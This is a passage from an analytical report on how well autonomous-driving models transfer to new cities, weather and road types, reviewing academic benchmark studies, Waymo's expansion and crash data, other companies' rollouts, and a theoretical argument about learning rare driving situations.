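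But the result is fragile, and cropping the images to squares made it disappear. Of the 18 self-supervised variants in the study, 15 had errors of 3.5 to 4.1 metres in Singapore and only two had errors below 1.3 metres. Naeinian and colleagues trained each variant once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and their tables give different errors for the best planner in Boston (0.79 metres in one, 1.38 in another). They also pretrained on nuScenes images and do not mention leaving out those from Singapore. If the pretraining data included Singapore's streets, this was not quite zero-shot transfer. The result would still be useful to a company, because unlabelled footage is cheap.

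A low ratio can also be misleading. One variant's displacement ratio was only 1.5 because its error in Boston was already 2.4 metres.

The same study gives stronger evidence for the continuity view. A supervised planner trained on both cities had an error of 0.69 metres and a collision rate of 0.22% across the two, while separate planners for each city averaged about 0.73 metres and 0.45%. One planner could therefore handle both cities at least as well as two separate ones, so by the definition from learning theory, Singapore was not a different problem from Boston for this kind of planner. The Boston-trained planner failed in Singapore because it lacked data from there.

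### Local data against more data

Naeinian and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, which covers four cities. In this benchmark the model makes a plan, a simulator moves the car along it for a few seconds, and the other traffic does not react. The researchers call this closed-loop, but it is open-loop in the sense used here. The score is

100 × no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

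Each term runs from 0 to 1. The first two terms multiply everything else, so a plan that causes a crash or leaves the road can score zero even if it is smooth. The table gives the scores of a supervised planner that uses cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances).

| Trained on | Hours of data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
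| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the planner trained on local data performed worse than three planners trained only on right-hand traffic. The margins are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that left-hand traffic is a separate problem. The Singapore planner was trained on only six hours of local recordings, which seems to have been too little to learn driving in general.

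Using the ordinary method with training data from all four cities raised the score over the local planner's by 19 points in Singapore and 23 in Pittsburgh, and lowered it by less than a point in Las Vegas. One change of pretraining helped the Singapore planner nearly as much in Singapore, raising its score from 41.0 to 58.2, but lowered its average in the three American cities from 48.9 to 31.6. In Pittsburgh, no change of pretraining raised the local planner's score by even half as much as adding the other cities did. The wide-image network that did so well on nuScenes raised the Boston planner's score in Singapore from 41.5 to 47.8, but it also lowered the Singapore planner's average in the American cities, to 39.8.

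### Transfer that works better one way

On nuScenes, the supervised planner failed badly when moved from Boston to Singapore but had little trouble in the other direction. When it was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, its error was 1.11 metres, only 1.3 times its error in Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues suggest that planners trained on right-hand traffic learn habits that do not fit Singapore. That can't be the whole explanation, since a planner going from Singapore to Boston also has to change sides. The Boston planner was also 3.55 metres off after just one second in Singapore, which looks more like a misjudged speed than a wrong choice of lane.

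In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained some driving models on 5,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset and others on 5,000 Boston scenes from nuPlan, another public dataset. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The models trained on Waymo's scenes coped better with nuPlan's scenes than the models trained on nuPlan's did with Waymo's.

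Both sets had the same number of scenes, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the Waymo data as more diverse. Its scenes had more vehicles on average (85 against 52), longer routes and more junctions, although nuPlan's scenes had nearly twice as many pedestrians.

The domain adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues is little help in predicting whether transfer is easier in one direction than the other. Its divergence term and λ, the lowest combined error a single model can achieve on both domains, are the same in both directions, so only the error on the training domain can make the bound differ. A developer also needs to know whether the training domain contains most of what the model will need in the new one. If it does, a company that starts in a varied, crowded city should find the next city easier than one that starts in a quiet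 suburb, even though any symmetrical measure gives the same distance from city to suburb as from suburb to city.

### Repairing a model without local labels

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested how much unlabelled footage of a new city can help a planner adapt to it. They transferred three vision-language models, networks pretrained on large collections of images and text, from Boston to Singapore and from Pittsburgh to Miami.

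The study compared nine ways of adapting the models. Its own method first locates the layers that cause the difference between cities. It feeds the model a scene from the new city, replaces the activity in one layer with the activity from a similar scene in the city it was trained on, and measures how much the driving plan changes. It then retrains only the layers where the plan changes most.

This was the best of the nine, but it reduced errors only slightly. Errors in the new city ranged from 4.5 to 5.1 metres before adaptation and from 4.2 to 5.0 metres after. They were still 1.2 to 3.2 metres larger than errors in the home city. When a model called Qwen2-VL moved from Pittsburgh to Miami, this gap shrank from 3.1 to 1.2 metres because its error in Pittsburgh doubled, while its error in Miami stayed at about 5 metres.

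The gap that remained after nine methods seems to favour the separate-problem view, but only weakly. None of the methods used correct answers from the new city, and the impossibility theorems already rule out any guarantee of success without them. The Pittsburgh models also trained on only 858 examples. Traffic keeps right in both Pittsburgh and Miami, so a change in driving side cannot explain the gap.

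Some of the performance drop in new cities may come from differences between datasets rather than between the cities themselves. In one Miami scene that Cui and colleagues show, the unadapted model planned a path 15 metres to the side because it was using another dataset's coordinate axes. Their figures also vary, with the repaired gap for a model in Miami listed as 1.9 metres in one table and 2.7 metres in another.

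The study also exposed a weakness of open-loop scores. Developers commonly give such a planner one camera image and the car's recent motion written out as numbers. Cui and colleagues found that planners trained this way barely used the image. They could still score well because a car's recent motion predicts its next three seconds well on most stretches of road. The planners used the camera input only after the researchers removed the numbers and supplied three successive images.

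In a preliminary test on KITScenes-LongTail, a small German collection of rare driving situations, every method had high errors. This is the study's best evidence for the separate-problem view, but it is weak because the errors could come from the rarity of the situations, the unfamiliar country, or both.

### Adapting while driving

Another approach is to keep updating the model while the car drives. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, updated about 0.01% of a model's parameters after each camera frame. One part of their training signal favours higher confidence in the model's perception outputs. The other measures the gap between the position the model predicted a moment ago and the position the car has since reached. The system discards any update that widens this gap.

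Tests of the adaptation method added artificial noise or weather to camera images. Severe noise raised the displacement error of UniAD, a widely used research model, from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25. Across six models, adaptation recovered an average of 36% of the lost accuracy and removed 30% of the added collisions. It recovered 58% of the lost accuracy in artificial fog but only 26% in artificial snow. On NAVSIM, where the model could adapt only once before planning, adaptation recovered 9% of the lost score.

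These partial recoveries may overstate how well the method works. A human drove the car in the nuScenes recordings, so the method was comparing its predictions with good driving. A driverless car would compare them with its own movements, and if it drifted steadily towards the kerb as planned, the comparison would not reveal the error. The main results also concern damaged images of familiar cities, and Fang and colleagues leave geographic shifts to a supplement.

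### Season, weather and darkness

A move to a new city changes many things at once. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained small models to steer and accelerate in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator that builds its views from real recordings. They then separately varied the setting, season, weather, time of day and whether the car met other cars or animals. A run succeeded if the car drove for 200 steps, a little under seven seconds, without failing, for example by crashing or leaving its lane.

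| Change from the training conditions | Average loss of success |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 29% |
| Autumn to summer, and day to night | 69% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, and cars to animals | 83% |

The worst combinations paired a new season with a change from day to night. But a city at night was no harder than a city by day or a country road at night, perhaps because street lights make the edges of the road easier to see. Adding up the losses from each change measured separately would not have predicted either result.

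Going from autumn to spring cut success by 85%, more than any of these combinations did. But the only autumn-trained model that Mallak and Maalouf describe was trained on a single recording, so the figure may reflect that recording more than the seasons.

The models behind these averages differed widely. The best model trained from scratch succeeded in 57% of runs outside its training conditions. When Mallak and Maalouf gave the same kind of model image features from large networks trained on general collections of pictures, success rose to 84–89%. With three conditions changed at once, the models with these features still succeeded in at least 85% of runs, while none of the models trained from scratch reached 50%.

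A model with the best features, trained only on dry summer days in the country, succeeded in 99% of runs in winter snow. This is some of the best evidence for the continuity view, because the improvement came from scale and needed no special treatment of night or snow. But those features took more than two seconds to compute for each image, which is far too slow for a moving car. The test is also limited, because staying in a lane for seven seconds depends on seeing the road in snow and hardly measures whether the model can stop on ice.

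More varied driving data also helped. On urban summer days, the model with the best features succeeded in 61% of runs after training only on rural days, and in 70% after the researchers added rural nights to the training data, which still included no city driving. Its success rate in the conditions it had trained on fell slightly, from 100% to 98%.

Mallak and Maalouf's headline result is a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the training recordings from 5 to 14, but the smaller set was recorded in spring and the larger one in summer. When both sets were recorded in summer, the gain was 4.8 points.

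### German streets

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in closed loop on 1,182 scenes that drones had filmed in four German cities and San Francisco. The planners had been trained on nuPlan's recordings from American cities and Singapore, which include far fewer pedestrians and cyclists. They received a map and the exact positions of everyone nearby, so they could not fail by misreading a camera image.

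The score runs from 0 to 100. A serious violation, such as causing a collision, makes it zero for that scene. Otherwise it is a weighted average of measures such as progress, distance from other vehicles, speed and comfort.

| Planner | How it works | Familiar cities | All new scenes | Munich | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
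| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, checked by rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |
| Recorded human driver | | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 |

The benchmark is close to saturated in familiar cities, where CaRL, PLUTO and PDM-Closed scored within about one point of each other. In the new scenes, their scores were up to 36 points apart.

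PDM-Closed lost nearly half its score, and a difference between training and use in the ordinary sense cannot explain the drop, because its rules did not come from training data. It caused collisions no more often than CaRL, but it covered only about half the distance that the human driver did because it kept waiting for gaps that do not appear on crowded streets. Scores on the benchmark therefore reflect how hard the scenes are as well as how unfamiliar they are, and both presumably hurt the imitation planners.

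CaRL had no German data either, but it kept most of its score. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that trial and error had taught it to recover from bad positions, and that its rewards closely matched what the benchmark measures, but they did not separate these explanations. CaRL was also the best planner in the familiar cities, so Germany did not require a new method, although a supporter of the separate-problem view might point out that the improvement came from a different training method. In Munich, CaRL did hardly better than the hand-written rules.

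The test's design affects the scores. Under the original scoring limits, even the recorded human drivers would have scored only about 65 in the new scenes, so the researchers relaxed the limits, for example by letting a car stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 30 centimetres. The traffic in the table also follows its recorded path whatever the planner does. When the simulated cars could react, PLUTO's score in the new scenes rose from 36.7 to 63.0, and CaRL's fell to 70.3. Much of PLUTO's apparent difficulty with new places therefore came from traffic that did not react to it.

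Canevaro and colleagues also disturbed the steering and acceleration to see whether planners could recover from small errors. In familiar cities, the strongest drifting disturbance cut Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 52.9, but CaRL's only from 93.9 to 87.1. This is the compounding of errors that Ross and colleagues described. In the new scenes, the same disturbance lowered Diffusion Planner's score by another 7 points and CaRL's by another 4.

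### From academic models to deployed cars

None of these models is close to one that a company would put on the road. The nuScenes planners learned from about two hours of driving in each city, and a fleet of 120 cars records that much in one minute. The planners also had to produce a plan for every scene, while a driverless taxi can fall back on remote assistance.

Their error rates are also in a different range. CaRL, the best planner in the German test, caused a collision in about one in nine 15-second scenes. The best Boston-trained planner had a collision rate of 0.49% in Singapore, which would mean about six collisions an hour if a car carried out each of its three-second plans to the end.

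A method that halves the errors of these experimental models may do little for a car that already drives thousands of miles without an error. If the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions also holds for driving, a mature system might even lose proportionally more when it moves to a new city. But companies also start from a better position, because their models have trained in more cities. Many of these experiments trained a model in one city and tested it in a second, and none measured how much performance a model trained in a dozen cities loses in the next.

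## How driverless services have moved into harder domains

When a driverless taxi company opens in a new city, it tests how well its driving system transfers. The system has usually trained in several cities already, and nobody is at the wheel to correct it, so the test is closer to this report's question than the academic experiments are. But the test has no controls. The company may change its software, sensors and vehicles between cities, and it chooses which streets to drive on and which results to publish.

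### From the Phoenix suburbs to 15 cities

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, gives these dates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of its own study.

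San Francisco was much harder than Phoenix, and Waymo took years to launch a driverless service there. Waymo (2018) was writing about the city's "dense urban streets" in October 2018, about four years before the public could ride there without a driver. The company had by then driven nearly 7 billion miles in simulation and was adding 10 million a day. Its eventual success is good evidence that a company can get from an easy domain to a hard one with enough local driving and simulation. Nobody outside Waymo knows how well the Phoenix software would have driven in San Francisco without that local driving and simulation.

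Waymo later opened four cities at once in February 2026, bringing its total to 10 metro areas, and then added Nashville. Denver, San Diego and Tampa raised the total to 14 on 1 September (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Two weeks later, Chen (2026) reported the opening in Las Vegas in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*.

| City | Waymo announces driverless operation | First public riders | Open to everyone |
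|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Houston | November 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| San Antonio | November 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| San Diego, Tampa | July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Denver | July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Not announced by late October |
| Las Vegas | July 2026 | 14 September 2026 | Not by late October |

Press counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. On 17 November, Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported 15 cities, while Aguilar Prieto reported 13 operating areas. Waymo's announcements add up to 15. But in late October Waymo was still admitting riders gradually in Las Vegas, and it had announced no general opening in Denver, so the count of 13 may include only the cities where anyone can hail a car.

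Denver has the clearest timetable. Waymo (2025) announced its arrival there in September 2025. *No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reports that ten months later the company was about to remove the specialists from behind the wheel. The first public riders followed twelve months after the announcement. San Francisco took much longer, and the continuity view predicts this kind of improvement.

Launch dates are a rough measure of transfer, though. Waymo tested in Las Vegas for several years before announcing a service there, according to Future Transport-News, so the time from announcement to opening understates the work. The company also raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), and a richer company can prepare more cities at once even if each one needs as much work as before.

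### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo now follows much the same steps everywhere:

1. People drive its cars around the city. Waymo (2026) began this in Sacramento in February 2026, and described it as the phase in which the system gets to know the city's "unique dynamics".
2. The software drives with a trained specialist at the wheel. Waymo compares its performance with a "proven baseline" and looks for anything peculiar to the city.
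3. Engineers refine the software where the comparison shows a need, check the changes in simulation and on the road, and put them into a regular release.
4. The cars drive with nobody at the wheel and carry only employees. Waymo (2026) announced this step for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa in July.
5. Waymo invites riders from a waiting list and later opens the service to everyone. Nearly 150,000 people rode in Dallas by invitation before the general opening there.

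Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that detailed maps also give validation a head start, so the service can be driverless from a passenger's first trip.

In the second step, Waymo runs software that works elsewhere on unfamiliar streets and measures how much worse it performs. Naeinian and colleagues ran the same kind of transfer experiment on Boston and Singapore, but Waymo's system is far better. Waymo must have this comparison for 15 cities by now, and those results would be better evidence on the continuity view than anything the company has published. Passengers ride in the cars only after the third step, so the initial drop in performance cannot be determined from the public record.

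### Are local differences "becoming fewer with every city"?

Waymo made this claim in November 2025 without giving a count. If it is true, the cost of adding each new city is falling because the software can already handle most of what the city contains.

Counting the peculiarities found in each city would not be enough to check whether new cities bring fewer of them, because engineers who drive less in a new city will find less. If they found 40 peculiarities in 100,000 miles in one city and 20 in 20,000 miles in the next, the count would have halved while the rate rose from 4 to 10 per 10,000 miles. A fair comparison would need the same number of test miles in each city, one fixed definition of a peculiarity, and some grading by seriousness, since one misread railway crossing matters more than ten awkward pick-up points.

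It would also help to know how the software performed before any local refinement, how much local data Waymo added, how many engineer-hours the changes took, and how often the cars requested remote assistance in their first months. If a refinement for Houston made driving worse in Phoenix, that would be an important sign, by the definition from learning theory, that one model could not serve both cities.

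Even good figures would need adjusting for Waymo's choice of cities. When Waymo made the statement, it was moving into Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which are warm, mostly flat and built around wide roads, much like places it already served. Differences should shrink across such similar cities on any of the three views, so testing the views against each other requires cities unlike the earlier ones. The continuity view implies that Denver should have needed fewer refinements than an equally unusual city would have needed in 2022, while the separate-problem view implies that the number should have jumped.

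### Freeways, snow and left-hand traffic

Waymo has been slower to expand onto freeways than into new cities. Its cars drove on California freeways for years before it offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, a spokesperson told Paoletto. By then the company had been running driverless taxis on ordinary streets for five years. New cities don't automatically get freeway rides. In August 2026, six months after its first public rides in Dallas, Waymo had not yet begun driverless testing on freeways there, which it called the "final step" before offering those routes.

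Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its cars entered closed construction sections (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It resumed them in late July and stopped again in November. Separate approval for freeways suggests that Waymo doesn't treat good driving on city streets as sufficient evidence of good driving on freeways, though it doesn't prove that freeways need separate software.

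Driverless public service is still largely untested in snow. Waymo designed its sixth-generation system for harsher climates after years of winter driving in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. Denver is its first city with regular heavy snow, but Waymo began carrying riders there only in September, so the first winter of driverless service has barely begun. Detroit would be a second test. In November 2025, InsideEVs' *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* listed it for 2026, but it was not among Waymo's 15 cities a year later. Waymo expects its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

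Heavy rain still interrupts service even in a city Waymo knows well. Waymo suspended its Bay Area cars on 18 November because of rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. It suspended them again from 23 November, this time before the storm arrived. City officials had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel that week, according to KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, so the second suspension may have been ordinary caution more than a limit of the software. But human taxi drivers could still choose to work.

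Waymo does not yet offer a public service in any country that drives on the left. It took cars to Tokyo in April 2025 to begin adapting them, according to California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*, and has since announced plans for London and Singapore. Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* still described Tokyo and London as plans in September 2026, seventeen months after the cars went to Tokyo. Waymo took twelve months to open its service in Denver. The comparison is a poor guide to technical difficulty, because foreign regulators set their own pace and Waymo may have put American cities first. For now, Waymo's record supports the continuity view within the United States, in warm weather and below freeway speeds, but provides little evidence about moves into harder domains.

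### What the crash record covers

Waymo's published comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers now covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
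| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. It does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

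The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes, Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to match. Without this increase, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

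Waymo's injury crash rate varies little between the cities in the table. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo has 1.2 times as many. If dense city streets were a separate problem for Waymo's system, we might expect its rate to rise at least as steeply as the human one.

Waymo decides when a city is ready. If it delays each launch until its cars meet a fixed standard, crash rates will be similar everywhere, whether the standard took two months to reach or four years. The table therefore provides little evidence about how much of the work carried over from one city to the next, although it is good evidence that Waymo's methods can reach that standard in five different places.

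The IIHS study found less even results across cities. It counted every crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, with or without injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. San Francisco has the largest improvement over human drivers in Waymo's own figures, but a much smaller one in the independent study. Better software may explain some of this difference, since about four-fifths of Waymo's miles came after the study ended. But the two analyses also count different crashes, so comparing them can't show how much is due to the software.

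Both sets of figures leave out the domains where transfer is most in doubt. They exclude the ten cities Waymo has opened since Atlanta, as well as freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. Waymo's data include little or no driving in snow, and the comparison does not adjust for time of day. The totals also combine several years of software and hardware, so an old version's crashes count against the current one, and a recent decline in safety could go unnoticed for some time.

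Critics also point out that taxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people who could be injured. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are also down, by 82%. That seems a good answer, because counting those crashes doesn't depend on who is inside.

### Tesla, Wayve, Waabi and WeRide

No other American company's crash rate can be compared with Waymo's, because companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes* lists collisions by both companies in Austin, but readers cannot calculate Tesla's crash rate without its mileage.

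Tesla has been trying to expand its driverless service beyond the six metro areas it covered in July 2026. Nevada has approved up to 5,000 Tesla taxis for the Las Vegas area over twelve months, compared with 1,000 for Waymo, according to 商傳媒. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Launches Paid Autonomous Ride Service in Three Cities* (2026) gives 2 September as the expected date for Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab to open to the public. The permit is only an upper limit, and neither report describes how the cars drive.

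Tesla lets its software drive almost anywhere with a person watching, but only in a handful of warm places without one. In its list of lessons, Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", a phrase that Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* took to be aimed at Tesla. Waymo argues that a person watching resolves situations that the car must handle once it is alone. Tesla had already removed the human supervisors from some of its cars when Waymo published the list, so driver assistance can lead to driverless operation. But Waymo is surely right that supervised driving hides problems, even though it has an obvious interest in saying so, since the standards it recommends favour its own head start, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observed.

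All of Wayve's evidence so far comes from supervised driving. In September 2026 it began carrying Uber passengers in London, where the streets are narrow, the layout is medieval and pedestrians cross wherever they like. Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised", and a photograph with Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to take over. The Irish Times nevertheless called the cars driverless in its headline, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026).

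London is a hard domain, but it is also the one that Wayve, a British company, knows best, so its drives in unfamiliar cities are more direct evidence of transfer. Wayve sends cars abroad on what it calls a Global Road Trip to test how well its software generalises. A smooth drive through a new city on the first day counts against the strongest version of the separate-problem view, in which the software should fail at once. To compare these drives with driverless service, we would need to know how often the person behind the wheel took over per thousand miles in each city, and who chose the routes.

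Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, expanded from highways to ordinary streets, the opposite of Waymo's order. Waabi (2026) dates this expansion to early 2025. More recently, the company moved its software from a Peterbilt truck to a Volvo with different sensors, controls and dimensions. It describes this as zero-shot transfer, without any new data or retraining, and says the Volvo drove on highways and city streets without human intervention from the first mile.

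If that is accurate, it is a notable result about moving between vehicles. Waymo is more cautious when it changes cars, and had a specialist on board when it began testing its software in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 in July. But driving a new truck on familiar kinds of road is a different test from handling new conditions such as snow, and Waabi gives no mileage or failure rate for either of its moves. Its announcement does not mention driving with an empty cab, so for now the result counts as a demonstration.

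WeRide, from Guangzhou in southern China, began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi in 2021 with safety operators on board, and in November 2025 it and Uber announced rides there without them. A system that a company developed on Chinese streets can evidently be made to work in the Gulf, but this was far from zero-shot transfer, since WeRide had already operated there for four years. Abu Dhabi is also a favourable place to try, because traffic drives on the right, as in China, and it never snows.

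### Routes, maps and remote staff

Sceptics object to all of this evidence more generally, because a company may bring its service to a new city by making the city easier for the driving software, without the software having generalised much.

Driverless services can enter a harder city by choosing which streets to serve. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) conceded that Waymo does not cover the whole of any city, a limitation that "critics are keen to point out". In Las Vegas the service began with 24 square miles. If Waymo left out the most difficult junctions, its service there does not show that its cars can handle the whole city. The zones do grow, which partly answers this objection. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities, including a stretch of coast south of Los Angeles and an area around La Jolla in San Diego. An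 outsider could test the objection by checking whether the roads that Waymo adds last are the ones where human drivers crash most.

Maps are another candidate. A detailed map gives a car the locations of lanes, signs and signals in advance, so its software can focus on whatever has changed. Waymo calls the map a "prior", meaning information the car starts with and then weighs against what its sensors detect, and says that automated systems keep it up to date. Critics tend to assume that Waymo's cars couldn't drive without one. Both could be partly right, and Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how much worse its cars drive in simulation with the map removed or made inaccurate. Even if the cars do depend on maps, the same mapping method works in any city, so expansion would cost more but each city wouldn't be a new research problem.

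Remote assistance is the hardest reason to dismiss for doubting that the cars handle harder domains on their own. Waymo answers such doubts by saying that an independent audit found its practice in line with the industry's best, and that remote help has been part of the design from the start. It also calls this help "part of the reason" it has been able to expand safely, which concedes much of the sceptics' case. Waymo also argues that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars were unable to handle the difficult situations people meet. But a car can also avoid crashing by stopping at a confusing scene and waiting for advice, so a low crash rate doesn't show how often the cars need help. The number of requests per mile in each new city would help to show that.

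## Why rare driving situations are hard to learn from data

A company can send cars out to record ordinary driving in a new city, but it has to wait for them to come across a mattress on the freeway or a police officer waving cars through a red light. The continuity view depends on errors in such scenes falling reasonably fast as the company's cars drive more miles. In May 2026, two executives of Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance systems, argued that these errors fall extremely slowly.

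### How common examples drown out rare ones

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small neural network that learns to choose between two answers. Stochastic gradient descent trains the network one example at a time, comparing its answer with the recorded one and adjusting its weights slightly.

Nine examples in ten are of one common type, where either of two answers is right. For instance, a driver behind a parked van may pull out now or wait for a bigger gap, and the recording shows only what that driver did. The remaining tenth is spread across a great many rare types, each with a single right answer.

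Take a rare type that makes up a share p of all examples. The argument then has four steps:

1. Each time the rare type appears, it pushes the network's weights in the right direction. After T examples it has appeared about pT times, so the total push, or signal, is about pT.
2. The common examples push the weights too. Even a network that correctly gives each answer a probability of one half gets a small push towards whichever answer the driver happened to choose. These pushes cancel on average, but their sum wanders like a random walk and grows as √T. They are spread over the d dimensions of the input, so the noise in the one direction that matters for the rare type is about √(T/d).
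3. Dividing the signal by the noise gives p√(Td).
4. The network can learn the rare type reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, so it needs T to be at least about 1/(dp²).

If d is 10,000 and the rare type is one example in a million, the network needs 100 million examples, which contain the rare type 100 times. If the type is ten times rarer, the network needs 10 billion examples, which contain it 1,000 times. In this model, a rarer type appears less often, and the network also has to see it more times before it learns anything.

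### From one rare type to the whole tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the rare types follow Zipf's law, in which the probability of the i-th most common type is proportional to i to the power −β. Word frequencies roughly follow this law. The tail is heavier when β is closer to 1.

Suppose the network has trained long enough to learn the i most common types and none of the others. Its error ε is then roughly the total probability of all the rarer types, which is proportional to i to the power −(β−1). The type at the boundary has a probability p proportional to i to the power −β, and so to ε to the power β/(β−1). Putting this p into 1/(dp²) gives

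T ≈ 1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

Turned round, the error falls in proportion to T to the power −(β−1)/2β.

With β = 1.25, the exponent 2β/(β−1) is 10, so each tenfold cut in error takes 10¹⁰ times as much data. The table compares this with a learner that is unaffected by noise and needs to see each type only once, so T is about 1/p.

| β | Data for a tenfold cut in error, with noise | Data for the same cut if one sighting is enough |
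|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | × 10,000,000,000 | × 100,000 |
| 1.5 | × 1,000,000 | × 1,000 |
| 2 | × 10,000 | × 100 |
| 3 | × 1,000 | × 32 |

Noise squares the amount of data needed, but a heavy tail requires a lot of data even without noise. The result therefore depends heavily on β, whose values Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose as illustrations rather than estimating them from driving data.

### What the argument assumes

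The weakest assumption is in the appendix, where the right answers for the rare types "may be chosen arbitrarily", for example by tossing a coin for each. Learning the right answers for a thousand rare types then gives a network no information about the next one. So the construction assumes that a car can't learn one rare case from others, but whether it can is what the continuity and many-solutions views disagree about. The no-free-lunch theorem has the same weakness when it is used as an argument about driving.

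Relaxing the assumption greatly reduces the data needed. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of debris, each appearing in one example in a billion. If the network has to learn each kind separately, and d is again 10,000, it needs about 10¹⁴ examples. If one rule, such as "do not drive into it", covers all of them, the rule applies to one example in a million and the network needs only 10⁸ examples, a million times fewer.

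Some evidence suggests that driving models learn across cases. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that more data gave models "combinatorial generalization", which helped them handle new scenarios without training on them. However, the data covered 23 kinds of scenario, so the result is limited evidence about very rare situations.

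The derivation also does not calculate how long the estimated noise lasts during training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's appendix describes a set of weights that solves the whole task. With those weights, the parts of the network that handle rare types switch off whenever a common example comes in, so they receive no gradient from it. Common examples would then stop disturbing what the network has learned about rare ones, so the noise estimate must describe an earlier stage of training.

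The paper's claim of "fundamental information-theoretic limits" is also too strong, because such limits would apply to every possible learner and the paper's limit applies to one training procedure. A learner that stored each rare example with its answer would avoid the noise entirely, although it would still have to see each type of example once.

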